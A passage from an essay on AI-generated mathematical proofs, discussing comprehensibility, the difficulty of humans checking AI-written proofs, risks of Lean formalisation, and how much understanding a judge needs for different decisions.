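Rewriting a proof that nobody understands today may make it easier to understand. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares this with understanding computer programs. For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky worked on a system that searched programs for familiar patterns and replaced them with references to a shared library, in the hope that the shorter program would be easier to understand. Proofs could become shorter in the same way, by using concepts mathematicians already know and naming repeated arguments. The rewritten Riemann proof is already far shorter than the original.

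A short proof can still be hard to understand. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* describes a half-page computer proof from 1996 with substitutions so strange that nobody had found them in 60 years. A reader could check every line of such a proof and still not see where the idea came from. By contrast, Physics World reports that the proof Liam Price got from ChatGPT had an unusual starting point that led naturally to the result in less than a page.

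### The person who watches for errors

Tanswell and Berg think people are badly suited to checking AI-written proofs. They use Cory Doctorow's term *reverse centaur* for arrangements where the machine does the creative work and a person watches for mistakes. Mathematicians who review a colleague's paper often look at the main idea and trust the routine passages, where a competent author rarely goes wrong. But an AI system may make a mistake anywhere and make it look convincing. Staying alert for errors also becomes harder as they become rarer.

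Tanswell and Berg are not satisfied with translating the proof into Lean, because an AI system does the translating. Lean may reject a faulty translation of a correct proof, or accept a translation that proves something trivial. As in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, these risks mainly affect people who want to rely on the written argument, and matter much less for establishing that a theorem is true when experts have vetted its formal statement.

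### Knowledge without understanding

People learn many things from instruments they do not understand. Someone can know the temperature from a thermometer without knowing why the liquid rises. Similarly, in mathematics, a computer search established that a standard Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. The search does not explain why the number is 17, but Tanswell and Berg doubt that anybody still thinks it worth looking for an error. People who do worry can follow Buzzard's advice to "choose your level of paranoia" by running the search on another machine or formalising the argument.

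In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) points out that people already accept software without understanding how it works. A neural network that beats grandmasters at chess is a working program, although nobody can find its chess insight in its numbers. David Hilbert's formal definition of a proof doesn't require understanding either, just a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The Riemann proof meets that definition, although most proofs in journals do not.

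It seems that mathematicians can know a theorem is true without understanding why. Whether or not they call the Lean code a proof, they now have at least as much reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis as many results they accept on a colleague's word. But they cannot use the code's methods on another problem until somebody explains them.

How much a judge has to understand therefore depends on the task.

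| What the judge must decide | What a trustworthy check can supply | What somebody still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a theorem is true | Verification of every step | The formal statement and its definitions |
| Whether a written proof works | Verification of a formal version | The written argument, or how it matches the formal version |
| Whether to follow a treatment recommendation | Results for earlier patients | Whether this patient resembles them, and which outcomes matter |
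| Whether a paper or plan omits something | Comparison with a list of requirements | What belongs on the list |
| Whether a new concept is useful | Confirmation that theorems about it are true | The problems it might help to solve |

The judge can get some of this understanding from other people. People who have never studied number theory, for example, can rely on the experts who vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. But if an AI system stated a theorem using a concept that no person had grasped, no expert could yet vet the statement. A proof checker could confirm that the theorem followed from its definitions, but somebody would have to learn the concept before anyone could say what the theorem meant.
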